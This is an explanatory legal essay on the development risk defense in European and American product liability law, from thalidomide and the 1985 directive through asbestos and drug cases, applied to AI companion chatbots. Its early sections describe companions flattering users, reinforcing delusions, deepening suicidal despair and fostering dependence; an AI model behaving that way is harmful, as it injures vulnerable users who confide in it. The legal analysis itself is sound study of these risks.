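# The development risk defense and liability for psychological harm from AI companions

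## What the development risk defense is and why AI companions test it

The development risk defense is a rule of product liability, the law that decides who pays when a product injures someone. It frees a manufacturer from liability if the manufacturer proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it supplied the product. European governments wrote the rule into a common directive in 1985, when a product meant a physical object or electricity. A revised directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, keeps the defense and extends the regime to software, including chatbots that people use as friends, romantic partners and confidants. This raises the question of whether the maker of such a chatbot should escape liability for injuring a user's mental health because the technology was new.

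The answer depends heavily on when the maker supplied or changed the app and what anyone could have found out about the danger by then. It also depends on a few legal concepts that are narrower than their everyday names suggest.

### Fault, defect and proof

Someone who sues over an accident usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the other side failed to take reasonable care. This is difficult when a mass-produced product caused the harm. A patient who falls ill after taking a drug does not know which tests the company ran, what its chemists wrote to each other or what a more careful company would have done. Under strict liability the patient does not need to prove carelessness, because the maker pays for harm caused by a defective product either way. The Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives much the same rationale in its October 2026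 consultation, *Product liability*. It says that consumers may know far less than the company about how a product works, and that a claim without proof of fault was meant to give them a simpler route to compensation.

Strict liability requires a defect, so it does not cover every injury. A kitchen knife is not defective just because a cook cuts a finger on it. Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), a product is defective when it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, what use one could reasonably expect and when the maker put it into circulation. Under the revised directive, a product is also defective when it lacks the safety that the law requires. Under both directives, the test concerns the product, not the maker's conduct, so a company can run every trial that a regulator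 demands and still sell a defective drug.

Lawyers commonly sort defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plan, as when a machine fills one batch of tablets with ten times the intended dose. A design defect is in the plan itself, so it affects every tablet. A failure to warn leaves out information that would have let the user avoid the harm, such as a note that the tablet is dangerous with alcohol. *The State of the Art Defence* (Tsui, 2013) applies this division to medicines. The European test does not formally depend on these categories, but they help to show where the development risk defense matters. Makers know that machines sometimes misfill a batch, so they can rarely claim that this danger was undiscoverable. The defense fits hidden design dangers much better, and also missing warnings, since nobody can warn of a danger that nobody can detect.

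Claims about companion apps will mostly concern design and warnings, because everyone on a given version talks to the same underlying model. Claimants will likely argue that the company designed the app to flatter people or keep them talking, or that it failed to warn users and parents of possible harm.

Under the 1985 rules, the injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not negligence or fault, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal portal. The causal link can be the hardest of these to prove when the damage is psychological, because the user may already have been in distress when they turned to the chatbot. The maker can then avoid liability by proving one of six listed circumstances, for example that it never put the product into circulation. *Objections to the Development Risk Defence* (Stolker, 1990) criticizes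 one of the six, the development risk defense, which applies if the state of knowledge at the time of supply did not allow anyone to discover "the existence of the defect".

To use the defense, the maker has to show that nobody could have found the danger, whereas in a negligence case the victim has to show that a reasonable maker would have found it. This is a heavier burden than it may sound, because the maker's own honest ignorance proves very little. Even so, the defense makes liability depend on knowledge again, in a regime meant to compensate people without an inquiry into fault. The governments that adopted the regime in 1985 were divided enough over the defense to let each member state leave it out.

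### Four claims that are easy to mistake for the defense

Suppose a company launches a tablet for high blood pressure that scars the livers of some patients after two years of daily use. At launch, no published study contains any hint of the effect and no existing test could reveal it. Five years later, researchers devise such a test and publish their results. If the company can prove all this, the defense covers the tablets it sold during those five years. Those sales are a case of development risk because the tablets were already dangerous but existing science could not reveal the danger. The defense does not cover tablets sold later, even if nobody at the company read the research.

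Now suppose the company knew of the danger but could not avoid it. Its own trials showed liver damage, and its chemists could neither remove the effect without losing the benefit nor predict which patients would suffer. The defense would fail, because it excuses only ignorance of the danger. An English court reasoned this way in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), a case that 114 people brought after catching hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Specialists had known of the infection risk since at least the 1970s, according to *Comparison of Civil Liability for Defective Products*, although researchers identified the virus only in 1988. According to *The Hepatitis C case*, by the law firm CMS, the defense failed because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in an individual bag. The drug company would do better to argue that its tablet is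 not defective, because a leaflet that states the danger plainly changes the safety that patients are entitled to expect.

The defense is harder to apply when nobody knows how common a danger is. For example, three doctors might each report a patient with liver damage when nobody can tell whether the tablet harms one person in a hundred or one in a million. The defense depends on whether anyone could discover that the defect existed, and three reports give the maker at least a reason to look. But patients accept some very rare side effects, so the rate may help decide whether the tablet is defective at all. The company can therefore argue that the early reports revealed a side effect but not yet a defect. This argument has some force for medicines, and companion makers could try it too, since evidence of harm from a new kind of app tends to begin with single cases.

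A company can't establish the defense by showing that the rest of its industry missed the same risk. Every rival might have run the same trials and missed an effect that a university toxicologist had already described in a published paper. Industry custom can help a company in a negligence case, where the company is compared with a reasonable maker. But in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that the defense depends on the objective state of knowledge, including its most advanced level, and not only on knowledge within the industry concerned. For makers of AI companions, that includes the work of psychiatrists and psychologists as well as software engineers.

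Finally, a competitor may bring out a safer tablet a few years later. Under a separate rule in the 1985 directive's article defining a defect, a product is not defective merely because a better one comes along. A patient therefore cannot rely on the newer tablet alone to show that the older one was defective. The rule applies without proof of what anyone could have known, and it does not settle whether the older tablet's danger was discoverable.

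The phrase "state of the art" has helped to obscure these distinctions because it has several meanings. Tsui's title uses it for the development risk defense. The Law Commission's terms of reference for its *Product Liability* review, from December 2025, use it for the rule about safer products that come later. Other lawyers use it to mean the best feasible design or the industry's usual practice. A company that invokes the state of the art may be making any of these arguments, only one of which is that nobody could have discovered the defect.

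### What counts as an AI companion

An AI companion is a conversational AI system designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, such as friendship, romance or emotional support. Well-known examples include Replika, Character.AI and the Chinese chatbot XiaoIce, which each have millions of active users. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define the category by what the system provides to the person, "regardless of its designer's intention". By this definition, a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a companion to someone who confides in it every night. The category also includes some physical objects, such as the company Curio's stuffed animals, which use a language model to talk to children as young as three. Knox and colleagues cite an estimate by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 52% of American teenagers interacted with AI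 companions at least a few times a month in 2025.

European law gives a reason to prefer the wide definition, because it judges a product's safety partly by its reasonably expected use. People were visibly using general assistants for emotional support by 2025, so even a maker that markets its chatbot as an office tool will struggle to call that use unexpected.

The wide definition also suits the way chatbots come to seem human. Designers of social robots choose a face, a body and a set of gestures. *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* (Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, forthcoming 2027) points out that companion chatbots seem human mainly because of their language, so this quality often arises without deliberate design and developers may not fully control it. A maker could not rely on that alone for a defense, because a trait that nobody intended may still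 have been discoverable.

Four harms are at issue. The gravest is worsened suicidal thinking, where a chatbot's replies deepen a user's despair or steer the user away from help. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) notes that families have already sued over deaths. The second is the reinforcement of delusions. Models tend to agree with or flatter users, which is known as sycophancy, and steady agreement can strengthen a false belief that a friend would have questioned. The third is emotional dependence, which is reliance on a chatbot that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other sources of support. Knox and colleagues describe Replika users who felt guilt and shame at the thought of "abandoning" their companion by deleting the account or leaving it idle. The fourth is grief when a company alters or withdraws the service. Children in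 the 1990s were similarly distressed when their Tamagotchis, pocket-sized digital pets, died.

How often companions cause these harms is an empirical question, and there is also evidence of benefits. Teo and colleagues note that many users report relief from loneliness and that talking to a language model may have helped prevent some suicides.

The law treats the four harms differently. The revised directive covers only "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, and American courts have traditionally restricted claims for purely emotional harm. A death or diagnosed depression fits these limits far better than months of compulsive use or grief over a lost character. Grief is also a difficult case because the loss of the product causes the injury, and it is unclear whether taking a product away can make it defective.

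### Where companions strain the defense

For a blood-pressure tablet, a court can fix the date it left the factory and ask what science could have revealed by then. A companion app keeps changing after launch, as the company installs a new model, extends the app's memory or loosens its content filter. A company might launch an app in January 2023 and install a new model in 2025, after researchers describe a pattern of dependence among its users in 2024. If a user falls ill in 2026, the danger may have been undiscoverable at launch, but it had been published by the time the company installed the new model, so the choice of date can decide the case. The revised directive addresses this by also counting the period in which the product stays within the manufacturer's control, which for an app usually lasts as long as the company can update it.

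Updates also complicate the rule about safer products that come later. That rule makes sense when the safer tablet belongs to a competitor, but less sense when the safer version comes from the same company, which could have sent it to the same user months earlier. The Law Commission's terms of reference acknowledge that the rule may need amending for this reason.

Evidence about a drug's side effects also builds up in hospitals and journals, where outsiders can study it, while evidence about a companion's effects builds up largely on the maker's servers. Outside researchers cannot read those conversations, so public knowledge may lag behind what the company could learn from them. If the defense depended only on published science, a company would gain from keeping its records closed and never searching them. If it also covers what the company could have learned from its own records, very few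 dangers will remain undiscoverable for long after launch. Companies can fairly reply that privacy limits how far they may read users' conversations, and that a transcript does not show what happened after the user put down the phone. Both points are relevant to how soon a company could have found a defect, but neither shows that the defect was undiscoverable.

The difference that most favors makers is that the harm arises through conversation. No laboratory test can identify a dangerous sentence, because the same words may comfort one person and isolate another. Teo and colleagues describe "emergent vulnerabilities" that develop over the course of a relationship with a chatbot and that nobody can fully specify in advance. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* finds a similar gap in recent American laws on companion chatbots, which address explicit expressions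 of suicidal thinking but miss distress that emerges gradually and indirectly. A maker can therefore argue that pre-release testing had no realistic chance of revealing the problem.

Whether that argument succeeds depends on how broadly one describes the defect. Probably nobody could have discovered before release that a particular model, after several hundred exchanges with a particular lonely teenager, would tend to drift into approving of his despair. But many people could have discovered that it tended to deepen the distress of some vulnerable users. The blood case supports the broader description, because the producers knew that some bags were infected but could not tell which. A companion maker may be in much the same position with its conversations. It could answer that hepatitis C is a single virus for which researchers eventually devised a test, while conversations go wrong in countless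 ways. The strength of that answer will differ among the four harms, depending on when someone first described each of them.

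## From thalidomide to the 1985 European directive

### What thalidomide's makers could have known

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide without a prescription in October 1957 and promoted it as harmless even in overdose. The Distillers Company began selling it in Britain in 1958 and assured doctors that pregnant women could take it with complete safety. Many women who took it during a few weeks of early pregnancy, for sleeplessness or morning sickness, had babies with missing or shortened limbs and damaged ears, eyes or internal organs. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a pediatrician in Hamburg, warned Grünenthal that he suspected the drug was the cause, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. Distillers withdrew it in December. Most estimates put the number of injured children worldwide at about 10,000 or more, and many of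 the children died in infancy.

Neither country made companies prove that a medicine was safe before they sold it. In 1963 the Labour politician Richard Crossman, quoted by the British consumer research group Social Audit, complained that manufacturers could market any drug, "however inadequately tested". Companies typically measured how much of a new drug poisoned rodents, then tried it on small groups of patients. Grünenthal did not test thalidomide on pregnant animals. The company's defenders say that few firms did so at the time, and that a test on rats, the usual choice, might have shown little because rats tolerate the drug far better than people do. Critics reply that some larger companies were already testing drugs on pregnant animals in the 1950s. Doctors had also known since 1941, when the Australian eye surgeon Norman Gregg linked rubella in pregnancy to birth defects, that the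 womb does not fully protect a fetus. In 1962 researchers reproduced the malformations in rabbits, using a method available in 1957.

These arguments partly address different questions. What other firms did is relevant to negligence. The development risk defense depends on whether anyone could have found the danger, and on that question the rabbit experiment counts heavily against the makers. Their best answer would be that nobody in 1957 had a reason to choose rabbits. So the drug that prompted the reform may not have been a development risk at all, although most people in the debate that followed treated it as the model case.

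### Why the victims struggled, and Germany's answer

The British families had to prove negligence, and the law had not settled whether a child could sue over an injury suffered before birth. In 1968 a first group agreed to withdraw the allegation of negligence in return for 40% of the damages they would have received had they won. According to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, Lord Allen of Abbeydale later reminded the House of Lords that no British court had ever ruled on the makers' liability. In West Germany a criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers and scientists ended in 1970 without a verdict, after the company agreed to pay 100 million marks for the children.

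The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Liability for Defective Products* (1977), which the British government had requested in 1971, uses a 1938 case to show what was wrong with the old law. A Mr Daniels bought lemonade that contained carbolic acid, and he and his wife both fell ill. He won damages from the pub landlady who sold it because he had a contract with her. Mrs Daniels, who had no contract, got nothing because the couple could not prove that the bottler had been careless. A claim over a drug was harder still, because every expert in the field might side with the industry.

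Many of the people the commissioners consulted wanted a smaller reform that would require the maker to prove it had taken reasonable care. The commissioners rejected this, arguing that in a case like thalidomide a maker might well prove its care, and the children would still have no remedy. That is also the main objection to a development risk defense, which lets a maker escape liability by proving that it could not have known of the defect.

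West Germany passed a separate act for medicines in 1976, which took effect on 1 January 1978. Under the act, a company is strictly liable if a drug, used as intended, kills someone or causes injury beyond what medical science regards as tolerable. This liability expressly covers development risks but not minor side effects of a useful drug. In return, the act capped a company's liability at 500,000 marks per person and 200 million marks in total for mass injuries. Every company had to arrange insurance up to those amounts, and private insurers said they were willing to provide it. This is early evidence that insurers would cover unknown dangers, at least when the law capped liability.

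### Four proposals without the defense

In 1975 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission invited comments on a defense for any product that was "as safe as the state of the art would allow", meaning as safe as was possible when the company made it. Producers generally liked the idea. Supporters of strict liability answered that covering development risks was its main purpose, and in 1977 the commissioners agreed. They reasoned that many such products would not be defective anyway, because they would be as safe as a person is entitled to expect. A car sold in 1967 did not become defective in 1977 just because newer cars had safety belts. But where a product turned out to be unsafe, as thalidomide had, they thought the producer should pay "however careful he had been".

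Their economic argument was weaker. They pointed out that if a company makes 10,000 items and one is faulty, it can insure against the accident and recover the premium through the price. This works well for an occasional manufacturing defect, but a hidden design defect is in all 10,000 items, so the claims may come together and be very large. The Scottish commissioners recognized this problem. Insurers and others had told them that insurance against a drug catastrophe might be virtually impossible to obtain, and they suggested that the state might take on some of the risk for prescription medicines.

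The Council of Europe, an organization of European states separate from the European Communities, opened its own treaty for signature in Strasbourg in January 1977. The experts who drafted it discussed whether to say that a court should judge a product's safety as of the time of supply. They decided against it because they feared it would imply a development risk defense. They did accept that standards change. In their example, someone who buys a 1948 refrigerator in 1977 cannot expect a door that opens from the inside. But the producer would be liable for a danger that only later science revealed. Some of the experts objected that this would discourage research and keep advanced products off the market. The majority thought that a defense would bring fault back into the system and invite companies to use the consumer as a "guinea-pig". They also expected insurance to spread the cost over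 many products. As a concession, the treaty let states cap liability, including for development risks alone. The treaty never came into force.

The third British inquiry, the Royal Commission on Civil Liability and Compensation for Personal Injury, chaired by Lord Pearson, reached the same conclusion in its *Report* (1978). Lord Allen, a former member, gave its reasons in a Lords debate in November 1979. He conceded that it seemed harsh to hold a company liable for a defect that nobody could have found. But he thought it more unjust to deny compensation to people injured by a product they had bought expecting it to be reasonably safe, and he warned that a defense could leave the victims of another thalidomide with nothing.

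The European Commission had already taken this view in its September 1976 proposal for a directive, which made producers liable even if nobody could have regarded the product as defective given the science of the time. The Commission called such cases "extremely rare" and thought that a producer could spread their cost across all its customers. To limit producers' exposure, the proposal ended liability ten years after the product entered circulation and capped it at 25 million European units of account, a forerunner of the euro, for all personal injuries from one defect. The Commission argued that without this cap, nobody could calculate the risk and insurance would be expensive. A revised draft followed in October 1979, still without a development risk defense.

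### The bargain of 1985

The directive needed the agreement of every government. The revised draft stalled, and *Products Liability*, an article from the years of deadlock, attributes the delay to disagreement over key proposals and to the Communities' budget and farming crises. In March 1983 a British minister still would not act on the Pearson report until the talks in Brussels had ended, according to Hansard (1983). By then Margaret Thatcher's government had become the best-known advocate of the defense.

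Industry's case began with insurance. An insurer sets a premium by looking at past claims, and there are none for a danger that nobody has discovered. It may therefore charge a great deal, limit the cover or refuse it. The company would then carry an open-ended risk that it could not reduce, since by definition no available test would reveal the defect. Industry therefore argued that companies would hold back their newest products, because those carried the most unknown risk. In the 1979 debate the surgeon Lord Smith said the Royal College of Physicians feared that fewer new drugs would reach patients, with "a resultant net increase in human suffering". Lord Orr-Ewing said that the big American aerospace manufacturers each carried about $600 million of insurance, and that a manufacturer remained exposed for the roughly 20 years an aircraft stayed in service.

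The replies had some force. Lord Airedale doubted that liability would stop companies from innovating when new products promised good profits, and he expected it to make them do more research before launch. That is persuasive for dangers that more research would find, but less so for dangers that no research could find. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission had pointed out that producers already faced unlimited liability for negligence and could not buy unlimited insurance for that either. But they had also admitted that they could not estimate the cost of strict liability. They had no figures for how many claims failed only because the victim could not prove fault, and they learned little from the rise in American premiums because American juries, lawyers' fees and medical bills were so different. Neither side had good numbers, and the veto probably affected the outcome more than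 the evidence did.

In July 1985 the Council of the European Communities adopted a directive imposing strict liability, with the development risk defense in Article 7(e). The preamble justifies the list of defenses as part of a "fair apportionment of risk" between producer and victim. Under Article 15(1)(b), however, any member state could derogate by keeping or passing a law that made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects.

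The Commission's 1976 proposal would have made producers pay for development risks up to a ceiling. In the final text, the governments instead excused producers from these risks and set no general ceiling, although Article 16 allowed a state to cap total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items at 70 million ECU or more. In *Strict Liability for Product Defects*, a thesis on the British act that implemented the directive, Alistair Clark (1988) argued that the defense had upset the balance the reformers had worked out, and he doubted whether the legislation had been worth the trouble.

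The defense was meant to be provisional. The Commission had to report after ten years on how the courts had applied it, and the Council would then decide whether to repeal it. A state that wanted to remove the defense by a new law had to notify the Commission and usually wait up to nine months, plus another 18 if the Commission proposed amending the directive. According to the preamble, the aim of this procedure was to raise protection uniformly throughout the Community if possible. No uniform increase followed, and Article 7(e) stayed as it was.

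### The states that removed the defense

Few governments used the option, and most of those that did used it only for particular products.

| State | National law | Products without the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1988 | All |
| Luxembourg | 1989 | All |
| Finland | 1990 | All |
| Spain | 1994 | Medicines and food for human consumption |
| France | 1998 | Products from the human body, such as blood |
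| Hungary | In force when it joined the Union in 2004 | Medicines |

Norway has never joined the Union, but it applies the directive through the European Economic Area, an agreement that extends the single market to some neighboring states. France passed its law ten years late, after a scandal in which its transfusion services distributed blood products contaminated with HIV. Germany kept the defense for most products but not for medicines. It could exclude medicines without using Article 15 because Article 13 preserved special liability systems that already existed in 1985, including Germany's medicines act.

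The partial exclusions all concern things that people swallow or that doctors put into their bodies. Legislators made exceptions where they could remember a disaster or easily imagine one. No partial exclusion singled out products that might damage mental health, so a maker accused of causing such harm could plead the defense everywhere except in the three states that had removed it altogether.

### A product finished on delivery

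The 1985 directive was designed for physical goods. Article 2 defined a product as any movable thing, even one built into a house, and explicitly included electricity. It excluded unprocessed farm produce and game unless a member state chose to include them, until a 1999 amendment extended the definition to them in every member state. The text did not mention software.

The drafters also assumed that a product was complete when it left the maker. The test for a defect and the development risk defense both refer to the time when the producer put the product into circulation, a step the Strasbourg experts had defined as delivery to another person. The producer is not liable for a defect that probably arose later. Under Article 11, the victim's rights expire ten years after the producer put into circulation "the actual product which caused the damage", so the period is counted separately for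 each item.

Under these rules, a maker that learned of a danger the day after a sale kept the defense for the item it had sold. Any duty to warn the buyer or recall the item had to come from other law, such as negligence, which the directive left in place. The Commission had written in its 1976 memorandum that when safety rules became stricter, a producer had in principle no obligation to withdraw what it had already sold, and people who went on using the older product did so at their own risk. This was reasonable for most goods of the period. A company could not remotely change a refrigerator it had sold, and could use what it learned afterwards only to improve later ones.

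## How American courts treated unknowable hazards, 1982 to 1998

American law has no direct counterpart to Article 7(e). State judges developed most of the country's product liability law case by case, and they dealt with undiscoverable dangers mainly by deciding what makes a product defective. They usually started from section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, published in 1965 by the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements are not binding until a court adopts them. Section 402A made sellers strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous products. But its official comment j required a warning only if the seller knew or should have known of the danger through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". That sentence concerned ingredients that cause allergies, but most courts applied it to dangers in general.

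In most states, a product is not defective for lacking a warning about an undiscoverable danger, so the maker needs no defense. The injured person usually has to prove that the risk was foreseeable, whereas in Europe the burden of proof is on the maker. Manufacturing defects are an exception. If a soda bottle explodes because of one, the bottler is liable however careful it was. The courts disagreed about designs and, above all, about warnings.

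### Beshada and the case for ignoring knowledge

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court heard six asbestos cases together. The claimants were workers, or relatives of workers who had died, and some of the exposure dated from the 1930s. They alleged that asbestos had caused lung scarring and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and that the products had carried no warning before the 1960s. The makers replied that until then doctors had thought only textile mill workers were at risk, because they breathed far more dust than insulation workers. A federal judge in Texas had already concluded that the industry could have known of the danger by the mid-1930s. The New Jersey court did not resolve that dispute, but assumed that the makers' account was true and held unanimously that it was no defense.

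The judges used a test proposed by the law professor John Wade. The court assumes that the maker knew of the danger, even if nobody could have known, and asks whether it would have been negligent to sell the product in that form. A careful maker who knew what asbestos dust does to the lungs would have put a warning on the box. The warning would have cost almost nothing and left the insulation just as useful, so the product was defective without it. The judges acknowledged that the assumed knowledge was a legal fiction, which made the maker's actual knowledge irrelevant.

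The judges thought it fairer to spread the cost of injuries among everyone who makes and buys products than to leave it with the people who fell ill. They also argued that what is known about a hazard depends partly on how much the industry spends on safety research, so making companies pay for injuries from undiscovered hazards gives them a reason to do more research. And they doubted that a jury could decide what was discoverable decades earlier. Each side would have to call historians of science to speculate about what scientists could have found, and perhaps about what they would have found if the industry had spent more.

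The research argument has the same limit as Lord Airedale's in 1979, because no amount of spending reveals an undiscoverable danger. Economists have since examined that limit at length. The point about proof applies equally to the European defense, although a court's task is easier when the maker kept good records.

### Feldman and the shift in the burden of proof

Carol Ann Feldman, born in February 1960, repeatedly received the antibiotic Declomycin from her father, a doctor and pharmacist, between the autumn of 1960 and the end of 1963. Her permanent teeth came in gray. In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court had to decide whether the manufacturer was liable for failing to warn doctors.

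The published evidence had built up gradually. Declomycin is a tetracycline, a type of antibiotic. In 1956 a researcher reported that tetracycline collected in the growing bones and teeth of mice. A 1959 article described dark tooth staining in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had received massive doses. Lederle's expert said that the reports before 1962 covered only such patients and could not have shown what ordinary doses did. In November 1962 Lederle proposed a warning for all its tetracyclines to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA approved one for the others but not for Declomycin, because it saw practically no clinical evidence against that drug. Eight doctors complained to Lederle about stained teeth in 1963, and Declomycin carried the warning from that December.

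A jury had found for Lederle, and the judges ordered a new trial. They held that a drug company must warn of dangers it knew about or should have known about from information it could reasonably obtain. They took the opposite view from *Beshada*, decided two years earlier, on undiscoverable dangers, remarking that a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". They cited Wade, whose test *Beshada* had used, among its critics. They confined *Beshada* to its circumstances without overruling it, and observed that information available early on might have alerted the asbestos makers anyway. Later that year, in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1984), the same court confirmed that the 1982 rule covered all pending asbestos cases. It restated the rule in a 2020 decision, according to the New Jersey Courts.

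The retreat left patients with one important advantage. The maker, rather than the patient, now had to prove that the information was not reasonably available, because it had the expertise, often ran the tests itself and had chosen to sell the drug for profit. This brought New Jersey close to the rule that European governments adopted a year later, although "reasonably available" is an easier standard for makers to meet than Europe's standard of the most advanced knowledge.

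The judges also divided the child's treatment by date. Whatever Lederle could have known in 1960, it clearly knew of the danger by the end of 1962 and kept selling the drug without a warning, so it would be responsible for at least the extra harm done in 1963. Someone who uses a companion app for three years could likewise claim for the harm that followed the date when the company knew enough to act.

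### Brown, Anderson and the question of new products

In *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988), the California Supreme Court ruled on at least 69 related cases in which people alleged that DES, a synthetic hormone women took to prevent miscarriage, had injured them in the womb. The court held that a company is not strictly liable for the design of a prescription drug, and that its duty to warn covers only dangers that were known or scientifically knowable when it distributed the drug. Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for a unanimous court, accepted that the usual reasons for strict liability could apply to medicines, since patients cannot protect themselves and companies can add the cost of insurance to the price. But he thought the public interest in new, available and affordable drugs mattered more. The court feared that strict liability would make companies hesitate to develop new drugs, because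 later discoveries might add to their liability.

Three years later, in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp*. (1991), the same court extended the rule on warnings beyond medicines. Carl Anderson had worked as an electrician at the Long Beach Naval Shipyard from 1941 to 1976, often near people who were installing or removing asbestos insulation. He sued in 1984 over asbestosis and other lung disease. The court held that the makers could present evidence that nobody knew or could have known of the danger when they sold their products. It reasoned that without this rule, makers would become insurers, liable for any injury from an unlabeled product, and could protect themselves by printing warnings too broad to be useful.

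The court denied that this turned strict liability back into negligence. Suppose a company's own tests suggest that its product is safe while the wider scientific community knows otherwise. A negligence claim could fail because a jury might find it reasonable for the company to trust its tests. The strict liability claim would succeed because scientists already knew of the danger. This difference helps plaintiffs only when people outside the company know of the danger. Companion app companies hold most of the evidence about their products, so it may be more common that nobody outside could have found out.

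Mosk objected that the majority had misused his opinion in *Brown*. He wrote that *Brown* made a narrow exception for medicines because they save lives, and that the majority had applied its reasoning to insulation. His objection matters for any new technology whose makers point to the general value of innovation, because a court that follows the majority can excuse an unknowable risk without asking how valuable the product is. Justice Allen Broussard agreed with the result but emphasized its limits. In California a claimant can also argue that a product's design was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and on that theory, he wrote, what the maker could have known may not matter. A user of an AI companion could make this argument, although consumers may not yet have settled expectations about how a chatbot should treat someone in despair.

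### Knowledge at sale and knowledge at trial

The choice of rule matters a great deal for Anderson, who worked at the shipyard for 35 years. Under *Beshada*, the court judges the insulation by what is known at the time of the trial. By the 1980s it was well established that asbestos dust destroyed lungs, so insulation sold without a warning was equally defective whether it was sold in 1943 or 1963. Anderson would still have to prove that the defendants' products caused his illness.

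Under the California rule, the court first has to decide when the danger became knowable. If the Texas judge was right that this was in the mid-1930s, the makers could have warned Anderson before he started work, and he can claim for the whole period. If the makers were right that it was in the 1960s, the missing warnings did not make the earlier insulation defective, and he can claim only for what they sold later. He offered to prove that the makers gave no warning until the mid-1960s, that some later warnings were inadequate, and that the products stayed on sale until the early 1970s. That evidence would give him a good claim for perhaps ten years of sales. But asbestosis develops from the total amount of dust a person inhales, so experts would have to estimate how much of the damage those years had caused. Some of the dust he breathed in the 1970s probably came from insulation sold decades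 earlier.

The rule based on knowledge at trial avoids this calculation but holds makers liable for dangers they may have had no means of discovering. The rule based on knowledge at sale leaves the injured person to bear the losses from those dangers. It also makes the date of discovery the main issue in dispute, which gives a company a reason to argue that early evidence was too weak to count.

### Montana and Massachusetts

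By 1991 the majority in *Anderson* could describe its rule as the view of most states. Courts in Missouri (1984) and Hawaii (1987), among others, had held that the maker's knowledge was irrelevant. In *Sternhagen v. Dow Co.* (1997), the Montana Supreme Court went further than New Jersey had. Charles Sternhagen had worked for a crop-spraying business in the summers of 1948 to 1950 and later became a radiologist. In 1981 doctors diagnosed the cancer that killed him, and his estate blamed the herbicide 2,4-D. The makers disputed this and said that medical science had no reason to suspect the herbicide when he was exposed.

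In answer to a question from a federal court, the Montana judges ruled that evidence of what was known about a hazard in the past was inadmissible, whatever kind of defect the claimant alleged. They confined comment j to allergies and rejected the defense because it would bring negligence back into a law meant to give consumers the greatest protection. When the makers objected that this amounted to absolute liability, the judges replied that a claimant still had to prove that the product was defective, that the defect caused the injury and that it was traceable to the defendant. These requirements are a substantial limit in a case like Sternhagen's, in which more than 30 years separated the exposure from the diagnosis.

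Massachusetts moved in the opposite direction. In *Hayes v. Ariens Co.* (1984), its highest court had presumed that a seller knew of every risk at the time of sale. It abandoned this presumption in *Vassallo v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1998), in which Florence Vassallo claimed that silicone breast implants she received in 1977 had made her ill. The court reasoned that the law should encourage conduct that people are capable of, and that nobody can warn of an unknowable risk. Under the new rule, a maker would not be liable for failing to warn of risks that were unforeseeable at the time of sale or that reasonable testing could not have revealed. Baxter still lost because the jury had also found it negligent, and the court upheld that verdict.

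### The Restatement (Third)

*Vassallo* drew on the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. Under Section 2, a manufacturing defect makes the seller liable even if it took all possible care. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced the "foreseeable risks of harm" and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Section 2 uses the same phrase for warnings, so an unforeseeable risk cannot make either a design or a warning defective.

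Under comment m, experts already understand the physical risks of ordinary use for most products, so a claimant has little trouble showing that they were foreseeable. Drugs and toxic substances are harder because the human body may react to them in ways that nobody expected. For these, the comment excludes liability for unforeseeable harm and requires the claimant to prove that makers in the field knew or should have known of the risk. *Feldman* put that burden on the manufacturer. The difference would matter to a companion user, since much of the relevant evidence is in the company's files.

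### What a maker is expected to find out

Under *Feldman*, a maker must meet the standard of an expert in its field, whatever its own staff happened to know, and keep up with research. In areas that affect public health, it may also have to seek out information about how people use its product. If a substantial number of doctors or consumers complain, it must warn them without waiting for studies to prove the cause. A companion company whose support staff receive many messages from distressed users or their parents would be in much the same position.

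Comment m also requires a seller to reasonably test a product before selling it, and the law treats the seller as knowing whatever that testing would have shown, whether or not it ran the tests. The duty has limits, since reasonable testing may not reveal a rare effect that appears only after years of use. In a case about an AI companion, the parties would argue over which tests were reasonable. Simulating long conversations with vulnerable users costs far less than a clinical trial, but it shows only what the chatbot writes. The company would need to study real users to learn how the words affect them.

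As in Europe, a company cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors did no better. The classic American authority is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals decision about two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible because an entire industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Courts still give weight to custom, but Hand's point was that they must decide for themselves whether it is good enough. *The T.J. Hooper* was not a product case, but New Jersey's judges took a similar view of products when they said that "state of the art" covers feasible alternative designs as well as common industry practice.

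### Warnings after the sale

A maker that could not have known of a danger when it sold a product may still have to give a warning once it learns of the danger. *Feldman* required Lederle to tell doctors promptly, including those who already had the drug in stock. Section 10 of the *Restatement (Third)* makes this a general duty, which applies when a reasonable seller would give a warning. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. The people at risk must be identifiable and probably unaware of the danger, and the seller must be able to reach them with a warning they can act on. The risk must also be serious enough to justify the effort. These are tests of reasonable conduct, so a claim under section 10 is close to ordinary negligence.

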